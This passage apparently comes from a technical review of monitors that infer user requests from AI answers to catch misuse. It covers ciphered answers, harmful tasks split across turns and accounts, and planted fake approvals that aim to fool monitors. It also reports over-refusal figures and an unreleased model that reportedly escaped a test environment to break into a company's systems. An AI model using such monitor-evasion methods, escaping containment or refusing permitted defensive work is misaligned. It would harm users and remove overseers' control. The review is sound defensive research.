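| Probe on the fine-tuned model's activations | 97% | 99.5% | 100% | 99% |

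The probe is a linear classifier that reads the model's activations at the last token. Its training data included the first hiding scheme but none of the other three codes. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on unfamiliar ciphers, but adding one family of ciphers to its training data improved it greatly.

These results support the idea that activations can reveal harm in a message that a text monitor can't read. But all the encoded test messages were harmful, so a probe that had only learned to recognise encoding would have scored just as well. Such a probe would also flag customers who encode messages for harmless reasons. The researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the probe, or codes that a user teaches the model in a prompt instead of through fine-tuning.

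An answer in an obvious cipher is easy to notice because it isn't ordinary language and no inferred request explains it well, but the backtranslation defence's likelihood filter would release it. A safer system would withhold the answer or pass it to a monitor that reads activations. When the message is hidden in ordinary text, the clearest sign may be that the inferred request looks harmless but the activation probe's score is alarming.

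### Harmful tasks split across answers

A monitor that reads one answer at a time can infer every request correctly and still miss the task the requests add up to. When all the requests are in one conversation, the obvious countermeasure is to read the whole conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much this helps with AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email. They used 582 harmful tasks, each split into three to thirteen innocuous-looking requests, and a similar number of harmless tasks.

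At a false positive rate of at most 10%, a monitor that read only the agent's current message caught 78% of the harmful tasks, while one that judged the same message using the whole conversation as context caught 94%. Both used Google's Gemma 4 model. Neither monitor inferred a request from the answers, but an inverter could also be given the whole conversation and asked what single task all the answers would serve.

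A monitor also has to raise its alarm at the right time. To measure this, Pramod and colleagues marked a window in each conversation, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the action that completes the task. The monitor given the whole conversation raised its first alarm inside this window in only 43% of harmful cases. Nearly all the badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. The monitor with the best timing, at 50%, used one model call to quote the relevant passages and another to score them.

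A monitor's design also affects when it can block an answer. *THRD* (2026), a defence for multi-turn conversations, evaluates each answer after the user has received it and uses the result to decide how to handle the next turn, so the answer that completes a harmful task can still reach the user. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) describes a rival defence, TurnGate, that judges the conversation history together with the model's proposed answer and blocks the earliest turn that would enable harm.

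Attackers can also spread the pieces over several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets and split the work into tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic identified the operation by connecting evidence from separate sessions. Brown and colleagues built a monitor that does this automatically. It gives each new request a suspicion score, groups it with similar activity from other accounts, and has a language model review a group once it contains enough suspicious material.

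The test mixed simulated cyberattacks into harmless traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor stopped any part of it. With 100 times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones, the monitor caught 66% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1.5%, compared with 55% for an ordinary monitor at the same rate. With only ten times as many harmless conversations, it caught 81% to 87%. This suggests it would catch an even smaller share in real traffic, where attacks are much rarer. The review by a language model slowed only about 1% of requests.

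The monitor needs to look for inferred requests that are individually harmless but together form one harmful task. Grouping requests by similarity can miss these sets, because the pieces of a task may have little in common. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to place pieces of the same harmful goal close together even when their wording differs. The system reads only the requests and needs no account information. It interrupted 77% of harmful tasks while blocking fewer than 0.2% of benign requests, and attackers who adapted to it succeeded 18% of the time.

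### Answers that fit a benign request equally well

TwinGate did much worse in a retest four months later. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, split harmful programming tasks into pieces and collected benign requests for the same pieces of code. At the threshold chosen in advance, TwinGate stopped no attacks. Settings that blocked at most 1% of the matching benign requests blocked 43% to 63% of unrelated traffic. The retest used a different kind of task, and its version of TwinGate cut off long requests, so its results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. But they show how much a result can depend on whether the benign test cases resemble the attacks.

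A better monitor could not have solved the underlying problem from the text alone. Suppose three accounts each request one harmless piece of a program. They may belong to one attacker who will combine the pieces, or to three strangers who won't. If the requests, accounts and timing look the same in both cases, any monitor must treat both cases the same way. Sun and colleagues prove this, even for monitors that also use anything computed from the same records, including draft answers and activations. An inferred request is computed from the answer, so it can't distinguish the two cases either.

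They also calculate the best possible trade-off when each piece gets one attempt and nothing visible separates attack requests from benign ones:

attack success rate = max(0, 1 − B / D)

Here B is the average number of benign requests that the monitor blocks during one attack campaign, and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. In the paper's data, with 91 tasks and 11,393 matching benign requests, D is 1,998, or 17.5% of the benign requests. A monitor that blocked 1% of them, about 114, would leave the attacker with a 94% success rate.

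Stable accounts can make attacks much easier to stop. If benign users keep returning through accounts the provider recognises and the attacker uses new ones, a monitor can stop every single-attempt attack while blocking only about 0.8% of the matching benign requests. But this advantage shrinks if the attacker can retry. When the monitor blocks 1% of benign requests, the attack succeeds 37% of the time with two attempts per piece and 92% of the time with sixteen.

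Retries help so much because the attacker needs each piece to get through only once. If piece i gets through with probability rᵢ on each independent attempt, and the attacker can make R attempts, the chance of obtaining every piece is

∏ᵢ [1 − (1 − rᵢ)ᴿ]

If each of four pieces gets through half the time, the chance that all four get through is about 6% with one attempt per piece and 88% with five. In simulations, an automated attacker that learned only from whether its requests were allowed or blocked reached a 99.4% success rate, compared with 47% for one that never changed its approach.

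A defender can test for this condition by comparing how often the monitor blocks attack requests and matching benign ones. Across the settings that Sun and colleagues tried on unfamiliar tasks, the median ratio of the two rates was 1.03, so the monitors barely distinguished attack requests from benign ones. They suggest countermeasures that add information from outside the text or limit what users can do with the answers: reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts, limits on retries, and restricted tools. They did not build these measures, so the figures for stable accounts are the closest available evidence of their effect.

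The same problem can arise with a single answer. The provider should then go back to the prompt, where the user may have stated the purpose, as in the whittling example.

### Text that misleads the inverter

An answer can contain text meant for the monitor instead of the user, such as a false statement that a reviewer has approved the content. If the inverter or judge is a language model, it may treat the statement as true or follow it as an instruction. Hiding the prompt from the inverter doesn't prevent this, because an attacker can ask the model to include such text in its answer.

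The closest measurement comes from Brown and colleagues, who had six people attack successive versions of their monitor for two months with full access to its scores and groupings. One strategy was to plant fake classifier results and approvals for the monitor to read. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). Their monitor reads whole agent sessions and doesn't infer requests from answers, so an inversion monitor could do better or worse.

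A passage that comments on the answer's safety or addresses a reviewer is a warning sign. A developer could remove such passages, run the inverter again, and see whether the inferred request changes. The backtranslation defence is partly protected because the target model receives only the short inferred request, so a planted message would have to survive in that request to have an effect. A probe on activations does not give its verdict in words, so a planted instruction could not simply dictate it, although attackers may find other ways to fool the probe. The effect of these ideas against planted text in an inversion monitor has not been measured.

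An inverter that reads an AI agent's actions may also correctly infer a harmful instruction but wrongly attribute it to the user. This can happen when the agent, while working for an innocent user, follows instructions hidden in a web page or email. On such attacks, Pramod and colleagues found that a monitor judging the intent of the conversation's tasks had an AUC of 0.52, close to chance, while one judging the agent's current action had an AUC of 0.985. A monitor for agents should therefore stop the harmful action first and work out separately who asked for it.

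### The theory of filtering limits

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, prove that some filtering problems are out of reach for any filter with limited computing power. Their proofs use *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to create but take a set amount of time to solve. In the classic version, solving the puzzle means computing

r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

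where n is the product of two large primes. As far as anyone knows, a solver who doesn't know the primes must square a number t times in sequence, and extra processors don't help. The creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

The theorem for prompts is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a language model and a source of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. The attacker locks the harmful request inside a prompt that looks ordinary, and the model has time to unlock it but the filter doesn't. The attacker and the model need no shared secret.

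This is a worst-case result. Ball and colleagues construct a model that looks for such puzzles and obeys what it finds, and they don't claim that current models do this. The theorem shows that a filter that uses little computation can't protect every possible model. They conclude that providers must use at least as much computation for safety as for capability, but the proof doesn't show that this would be enough.

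The theorem about outputs covers filters that read both the prompt and the answer, so it also applies to a monitor that infers the request. It holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. However, it concerns outputs whose harm appears only after far more computation than the filter can do. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. The theorem therefore does not cover readable bomb-making instructions, though an encoded answer is closer to the case it describes.

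They also tested prompt filters. Meta's Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of 1,097 jailbreak prompts in plain text and between 66% and 88% when the prompts were encoded, depending on the code. In this kind of attack, the model decodes the prompt and answers in ordinary language. Examining the output should help here, because an inverter would have a readable answer to work from.

Both theorems assume that time-lock puzzles exist, and the constructions also need one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The classic puzzle fails if someone can factor n quickly, as a large quantum computer could. Newer puzzles rely on a version of *learning with errors*, a lattice problem that researchers hope will resist quantum computers.

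AI models have begun to find weaknesses in cryptography, which could eventually undermine these assumptions. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the AES cipher, but the theorems don't depend on either one.

A fast general factoring method would break the classic puzzle, but lattice-based puzzles could still support the theorems. Even breaking every such puzzle would undermine only the proofs, not the finding that the filters missed the encoded prompts.

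### A test plan

Someone evaluating an inversion monitor could proceed as follows:

1. **Write down what the monitor sees and when it acts.** Record whether it reads one answer, a conversation or several accounts, how it links requests together, and whether it decides before the user sees any text.
2. **Collect benign cases that match the attacks.** For every harmful task, include ordinary users who need the same information or the same pieces of code. Add harmless encoded messages and harmless answers on alarming subjects.
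3. **Fix the threshold before testing.** Choose an acceptable false positive rate and set the threshold on separate data. When Pramod and colleagues did this instead of choosing thresholds on the test set, the share of well-timed alarms on split tasks fell by about 12 percentage points on average.
4. **Test the inverter separately.** Compare its guesses with the known plain requests behind successful attacks. Then measure how often the judge or target model rejects the correct request. This shows which part needs work.
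5. **Test each failure condition separately.** Include codes that the developers didn't use in training, tasks split within one conversation and across accounts, and answers with text aimed at the monitor. An average over all attacks can hide a complete failure on one of them.
6. **Let attackers adapt.** Give them access to the defended system, and give some of them its code and scores. Report success after one, two, five and more attempts, with and without new accounts. Use a current model to write the attacks.
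7. **Judge what the attacker ends up with.** Decode the answers and put the pieces together before deciding whether an attack succeeded. For programming tasks, run the assembled code. Record whether the monitor acted before the harm was complete.
8. **Count alarms on refusals separately.** Pramod and colleagues found that most of the models they tried as monitors flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused at the first harmful step.
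9. **Run the same judge without the inferred request.** Keep the false positive rate the same, and let the attackers adapt to this version too.
10. **Use enough cases.** If none of 50 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 6%, and retries would raise it further. Repeat the tests whenever the target model, inverter or judge changes.

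## What false alarms cost benign users and how to set the threshold

Harmful requests are rare on most services, so even a monitor with a low false positive rate can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor catches 90 of the 100. The total of 100 has to be assumed because a provider can't directly count the harmful requests its monitor misses.

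| False positive rate | Benign requests flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 6.8% | about 68,000 | 0.1% |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8% |

AutoDefense had a rate of 6.8% with the 13B Llama 2, and the reverse-trained monitor flagged 2% to 8% of easy questions. In general, if π is the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the monitor catches and f the false positive rate, then

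share of flags that are right = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

For half the flags to be correct in this example, the false positive rate f would have to be about 0.009%, or one benign request in 11,000. Catching more attacks barely helps. With f at 1%, catching all 100 harmful requests would raise the share of correct flags only from 0.89% to 0.99%.

### A cheap filter before the inference step

A provider can improve these figures by inferring the request only when a filter that uses less compute marks it as suspicious. Suppose the filter forwards 95% of harmful requests and 1% of benign ones. The inference step then receives 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 benign ones. With a catch rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 6.8%, it flags about 86 harmful requests and 680 benign ones, so about 11% of its flags are correct. The system catches slightly fewer attacks than the single monitor but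 runs the inference step on only 1% of traffic.

The 11% depends on the two stages making independent errors, meaning that the inference step is no more likely to flag a benign request forwarded by the filter than any other benign request. That is unlikely, because the filter forwards benign requests that look dangerous, such as a student's question about nerve agents, and the answers to those requests are also the most likely to mislead an inverter. If the inference step flagged 34% of these benign requests instead of 6.8%, it would raise 3,400 false alarms and only about 2.5% of its flags would be right. If it flagged them all, fewer than 1% of its flags would be right, which is no better than a single monitor with a false positive rate of 1%.

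Correlated misses have a smaller effect in the opposite direction. If both stages miss the same well-disguised requests, the requests that reach the inference step are easier to detect than average. That step will then catch more than 90% of them, though the total caught can't exceed 90.

Combining different kinds of monitor may reduce the overlap. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores on jailbreak attempts were less correlated between an activation probe and a text classifier than between two text classifiers. They didn't report the correlation on benign requests, which is what matters for false alarms, and the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did. In their production system, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. At that rate, a million requests would produce 500 flags, and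 if only 100 of those requests were harmful, at least 80% of the flags would be false alarms.

A developer can measure the second stage's false positive rate on benign requests that the first stage sends to it, instead of guessing the correlation. A rate measured on ordinary traffic will probably be too low.

### False alarms that come from inferring the request

Some false alarms are specific to inversion, such as those that arise when an inverter is instructed to look for the most harmful request that could explain an answer, as Wang and colleagues' was. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic took a similar approach to unreadable text in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They instructed a classifier that judged answers, a predecessor of Anthropic's exchange classifier, to flag anything completely unintelligible and any use of a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. It would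 flag dialogue in an invented language, even if a novelist had asked for it.

The same instructions also tell the classifier to treat a cake recipe as harmless if nothing about it is strange, even though it could conceivably encode a recipe for a weapon. An inverter could similarly be told to name a harmful request only if the answer contains something that an innocent request would not explain. In the lock-picking example, advice about absent occupants would meet that test, but ordinary instructions would not. Wang and colleagues did not test such a rule, so its effect on the catch rate is unknown.

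Other false alarms occur when the inferred request doesn't fit the answer. The backtranslation defence's filter removes only some of these. Specialised material probably makes the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, which contains school and college exam questions, and 26% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA. The researchers suggest that the classifiers lacked the knowledge to judge the harder questions. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of them when tuned to be equally robust to attacks. An inverter must infer what the user wanted to know, which is harder than classifying, so a small inverter may do particularly badly on expert answers.

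A third group of false alarms would remain even with a perfect inverter, because the same answer serves honest and harmful users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In either case, a correctly inferred request could sound like the start of a poisoning.

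### How false alarms concentrate on certain subjects

A classifier's false positive rate can be much higher in one field than on average. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers against chemical weapons raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations from Claude.ai. They also ran the classifiers on 1,000 conversations about chemistry from WildChat. The target model itself refused 3.6% of these, and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, about nine times the increase on the Claude.ai conversations. The researchers didn't check each chemistry conversation for harm, so a few of the blocks may have been correct.

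Their work also shows that an attack result means little without the false positive rate. The first version, which withstood an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts by outside testers, refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Better training and thresholds reduced the refusal rate to about 1.7% for the same set of forbidden subjects.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on several over-refusal benchmarks in August 2026. A separate provider classifier blocked a substantial share of requests only for Anthropic's Opus 5, so the table shows those blocks separately from the model's own refusals.

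| Test set | Benign prompts | Opus 5: classifier blocked | Opus 5: model refused | Model refusals across all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% to 2.8% |
| PHTest | 2,027 | 3.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% to 5.7% |
| EvoRefuse | 582 | 10.1% | 2.2% | 2.2% to 11.9% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 13.0% | 15.7% | 15.2% to 45.2% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 17.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% to 32.8% |

The classifier caused nearly three-quarters of the wrongful refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, so testing only the model would have missed most of them. It blocked similar shares of OR-Bench-Hard's benign prompts (17.4%) and StrongREJECT's harmful ones (16.3%), perhaps because it covers only a few subjects and leaves the rest to the model.

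Current models make few mistakes on XSTest, so we learn little about them from a good score. Monitors can still fail it, though, and one layered defence wrongly refused a quarter of its safe prompts. FalseReject and OR-Bench-Hard are harder tests for new monitors. None of these benchmark rates estimates how often real users meet a false alarm, because the benchmarks deliberately use prompts that are likely to cause one.

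Jordan also found that searching for typical refusal phrases is a poor way to count refusals. Across all prompts, this method gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 33%, compared with 21% using two judge models, because GPT-5 mini often opens with such a phrase and then answers. For Opus 5, the phrase search gave 7%, compared with 11.5% using the judges. The backtranslation defence's phrase list could therefore both mistake answers for refusals and miss real refusals on current models.

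### Security and biology professionals

People who defend computer systems have to discuss attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate prompts from a US competition in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for requests for help making systems harder to attack, 34.3% for malware analysis and zero for reading logs.

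These refusals came from the models themselves, without a separate monitor, and newer models may do better. They matter here because the backtranslation defence will withhold an explanation of a piece of malware, even one the model has already written, if the model would refuse a defender's plain request for it.

The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation, such as being on the defending team, but only 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed these statements, the refusal rate for the same prompts fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. An inverter that takes only the answer as input can't penalise users for making these claims, but it also can't use a true claim as evidence that a request is benign.

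A refusal does more harm during an emergency. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an opinion article from Cisco's security research group, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate, so staff switched to a downloadable model, which delayed the response. Bianco points out that most organisations couldn't have switched so quickly, while attackers can choose a model that doesn't refuse. Refusals may hinder an automated defender more than a person, because it may be unable to rephrase a refused request.

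Anthropic deliberately accepted a high rate of false alarms in biology. It launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because the alternative was to delay the model for everyone. When a classifier flagged a request, the system passed it to the less capable Opus 5. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a retrained classifier had cut these switches by about 85% in testing, mainly because Anthropic had defined the benign uses in more detail. People asking about lab results or symptoms would see far fewer switches, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional drug development.

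### Access for verified professionals

Where the answer can't separate honest from harmful users, a provider can ask who the user is. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, relaxes the safeguards for approved security workers at three levels:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Individuals and organisations | Two days |
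| Red Team | Authorised attacks on systems to test them | Organisations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Organisations, up to 25 users | None |

A similar scheme for life scientists offers several Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

Verification changes the prior in the first calculation. If harmful requests are ten times rarer among verified users, the same flag is about a tenth as likely to be correct, so the monitor needs stronger evidence before it acts. The lower rate holds only if attackers can't take over verified accounts, which is presumably why Anthropic also requires multi-factor login and frequent replacement of access keys.

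The schemes also burden legitimate users. Individual applicants have to show a government photo ID, and approved users may still be blocked from permitted work. Small testing firms without recognised credentials need a year's registration, certified staff and evidence of recent work. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes how Anthropic's coding agent found a security flaw in the engineer's own product, but the safeguards then stopped work on a one-line fix. The engineer objects to handing over a passport and waiting days for permission to protect the product when criminals can use models that have no safeguards. This is one person's account, but it shows how a false alarm can leave a known flaw unfixed.

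### Matching the response to the probability

A monitor doesn't have to block everything it flags. It can log the case, answer more cautiously, or hold the answer for a person to review. Let p be the probability that the user asked for something harmful, B the harm that a response would prevent, and C its cost to a benign user. The response is better than doing nothing when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

To choose between two responses, a provider compares the extra harm that the stronger one prevents with its extra cost.

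The example below uses invented values. Wrongly blocking an answer does 1 unit of harm, and releasing a harmful one does 100. The fourth column gives the probability above which each response is better than the one in the row above. Logging is compared with doing nothing. The last column converts this probability into a false positive rate for the single monitor, which catches 90 of the 100 harmful requests among a million.

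| Response | Cost to a benign user | Harm prevented | Use when p exceeds | Highest false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the case | 0.01 | 5 | 0.2% | 4.5% |
| Answer more cautiously | 0.2 | 50 | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Human review before release | 0.5 | 90 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Block | 1 | 100 | 4.8% | 0.18% |

With these values, a flag from the monitor with a 6.8% false positive rate doesn't justify even keeping a record, because only 0.1% of its flags are right. If the two stages of the two-stage system made independent errors, 11% of its flags would be right, which would justify blocking. If correlated errors reduced that to 2.5%, its flags would justify only human review.

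For a door lock, where the harm might be a tenth as great, the thresholds would be several times higher, so the ordinary lock-picking answer, at 3%, would justify only logging. If the harm were a hundred times greater, the threshold for a cautious answer would fall to about 0.004%. That is below the 0.01% chance that an average request in the example is harmful, so the provider would answer every request on that subject cautiously, without waiting for a flag. Anthropic did something similar with biology when it launched Fable 5.

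If a monitor gives only a yes or no, its developers can apply these thresholds only to its flags as a group. If it gives a score, such as the share of its guessed requests that are harmful, they can apply the thresholds to each case, provided they have checked how often cases with that score turn out to be harmful. When the thresholds are applied only to the group, weak cases will get a response that only the strong ones justify.

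**Blocking** is the easiest response to explain to users, but it does the most harm when the alarm is false. Attackers can also learn from each block which wording failed.

**A more cautious answer** can leave out dangerous details or come from a weaker model. It spares benign users a complete refusal, but they may rely on a worse answer if nobody tells them about the change. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had apologised and promised to make Fable 5's safeguards on the development of advanced language models visible to users. Hiding the change would give attackers less feedback, but wrongly flagged users wouldn't know there was anything to appeal.

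Staffing limits **human review**. If the million requests arrive in one day and a reviewer checks 90 flags a day, the monitor with a 6.8% false positive rate needs about 750 reviewers. A monitor with a 0.1% rate needs 12, and the two-stage system with independent errors needs nine. At 6.8%, each reviewer would see a correct flag about once every eight days and might well start dismissing every flag. Review also delays the answer, which can make it useless to someone dealing with a live attack. Reviewing answers after they are released avoids the delay but can only limit later harm.

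**Logging** does not affect the user at the time and lets a provider combine weak evidence from many requests. It prevents little harm unless someone later acts on the log, and it creates a record of the user.

Once the provider has chosen a response, it can set the threshold by experiment. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding any of three limits:

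- an increase of 0.5 percentage points in false positives on WildChat conversations with several turns
- a false positive rate of 5% on single WildChat requests
- an increase of 5 percentage points on OR-Bench, the collection that includes OR-Bench-Hard

Separate limits stop a monitor from meeting its target on easy traffic while blocking too many sensitive requests. The chemistry result suggests adding a limit for each profession that the monitor is likely to affect. The false-alarm rate also needs checking after launch, because it can differ from the rate in testing. Cunningham and colleagues set their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, and it refused 0.038% of production traffic. On a service for toxicologists, the production rate could easily be higher than the test rate.

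### What the monitor records about people

Unlike a normal chat log, which contains what a user typed, an inferred request is a guess at what they wanted, and it can attribute to them a sentence they never wrote. If the lock-picking monitor logged the most harmful reading of every answer, it would record every hobbyist as a would-be burglar. An employer, a court or the police might read such a record as evidence of what the person asked, especially if the original prompt was gone.

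A provider can reduce this risk by labelling the inferred request as a model's guess, storing its estimated probability and the most plausible innocent reading with it, and never acting on it without checking the real prompt. The provider should also delete the guess if a reviewer clears the case. But keeping the prompt for this check stores more private information than keeping the guess alone, so making the record fairer to accused users reduces everyone else's privacy.

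Finding the right threshold also uses private data, because a provider needs to know what ordinary users ask. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers on harmless text from outside contractors instead of users' conversations, but they still used real Claude.ai conversations to measure the refusal rate. Professionals who seek relief from false alarms may have to give up more privacy, because Anthropic requires data retention for members of its security programme so that it can watch for misuse. Organisations that are already exempt from retention for its Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work, so techtipsy's complaint that applicants lose any exemption is too broad, though it may be true for customers whose exemptions cover only other models.

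The inverter is a privacy risk. An employee or intruder could run it on text that a customer published, or on saved answers whose prompts the provider had promised to delete. Even the gist of a prompt may expose a medical question or a business plan.

The provider should therefore restrict access to the inverter as tightly as access to the prompts, and log every use. It should also keep inferred requests out of ordinary customer dashboards, where a manager could read a rough version of what an employee asked. If the provider ran the inverter only on cases that a first filter had flagged, it would record guesses about fewer people.
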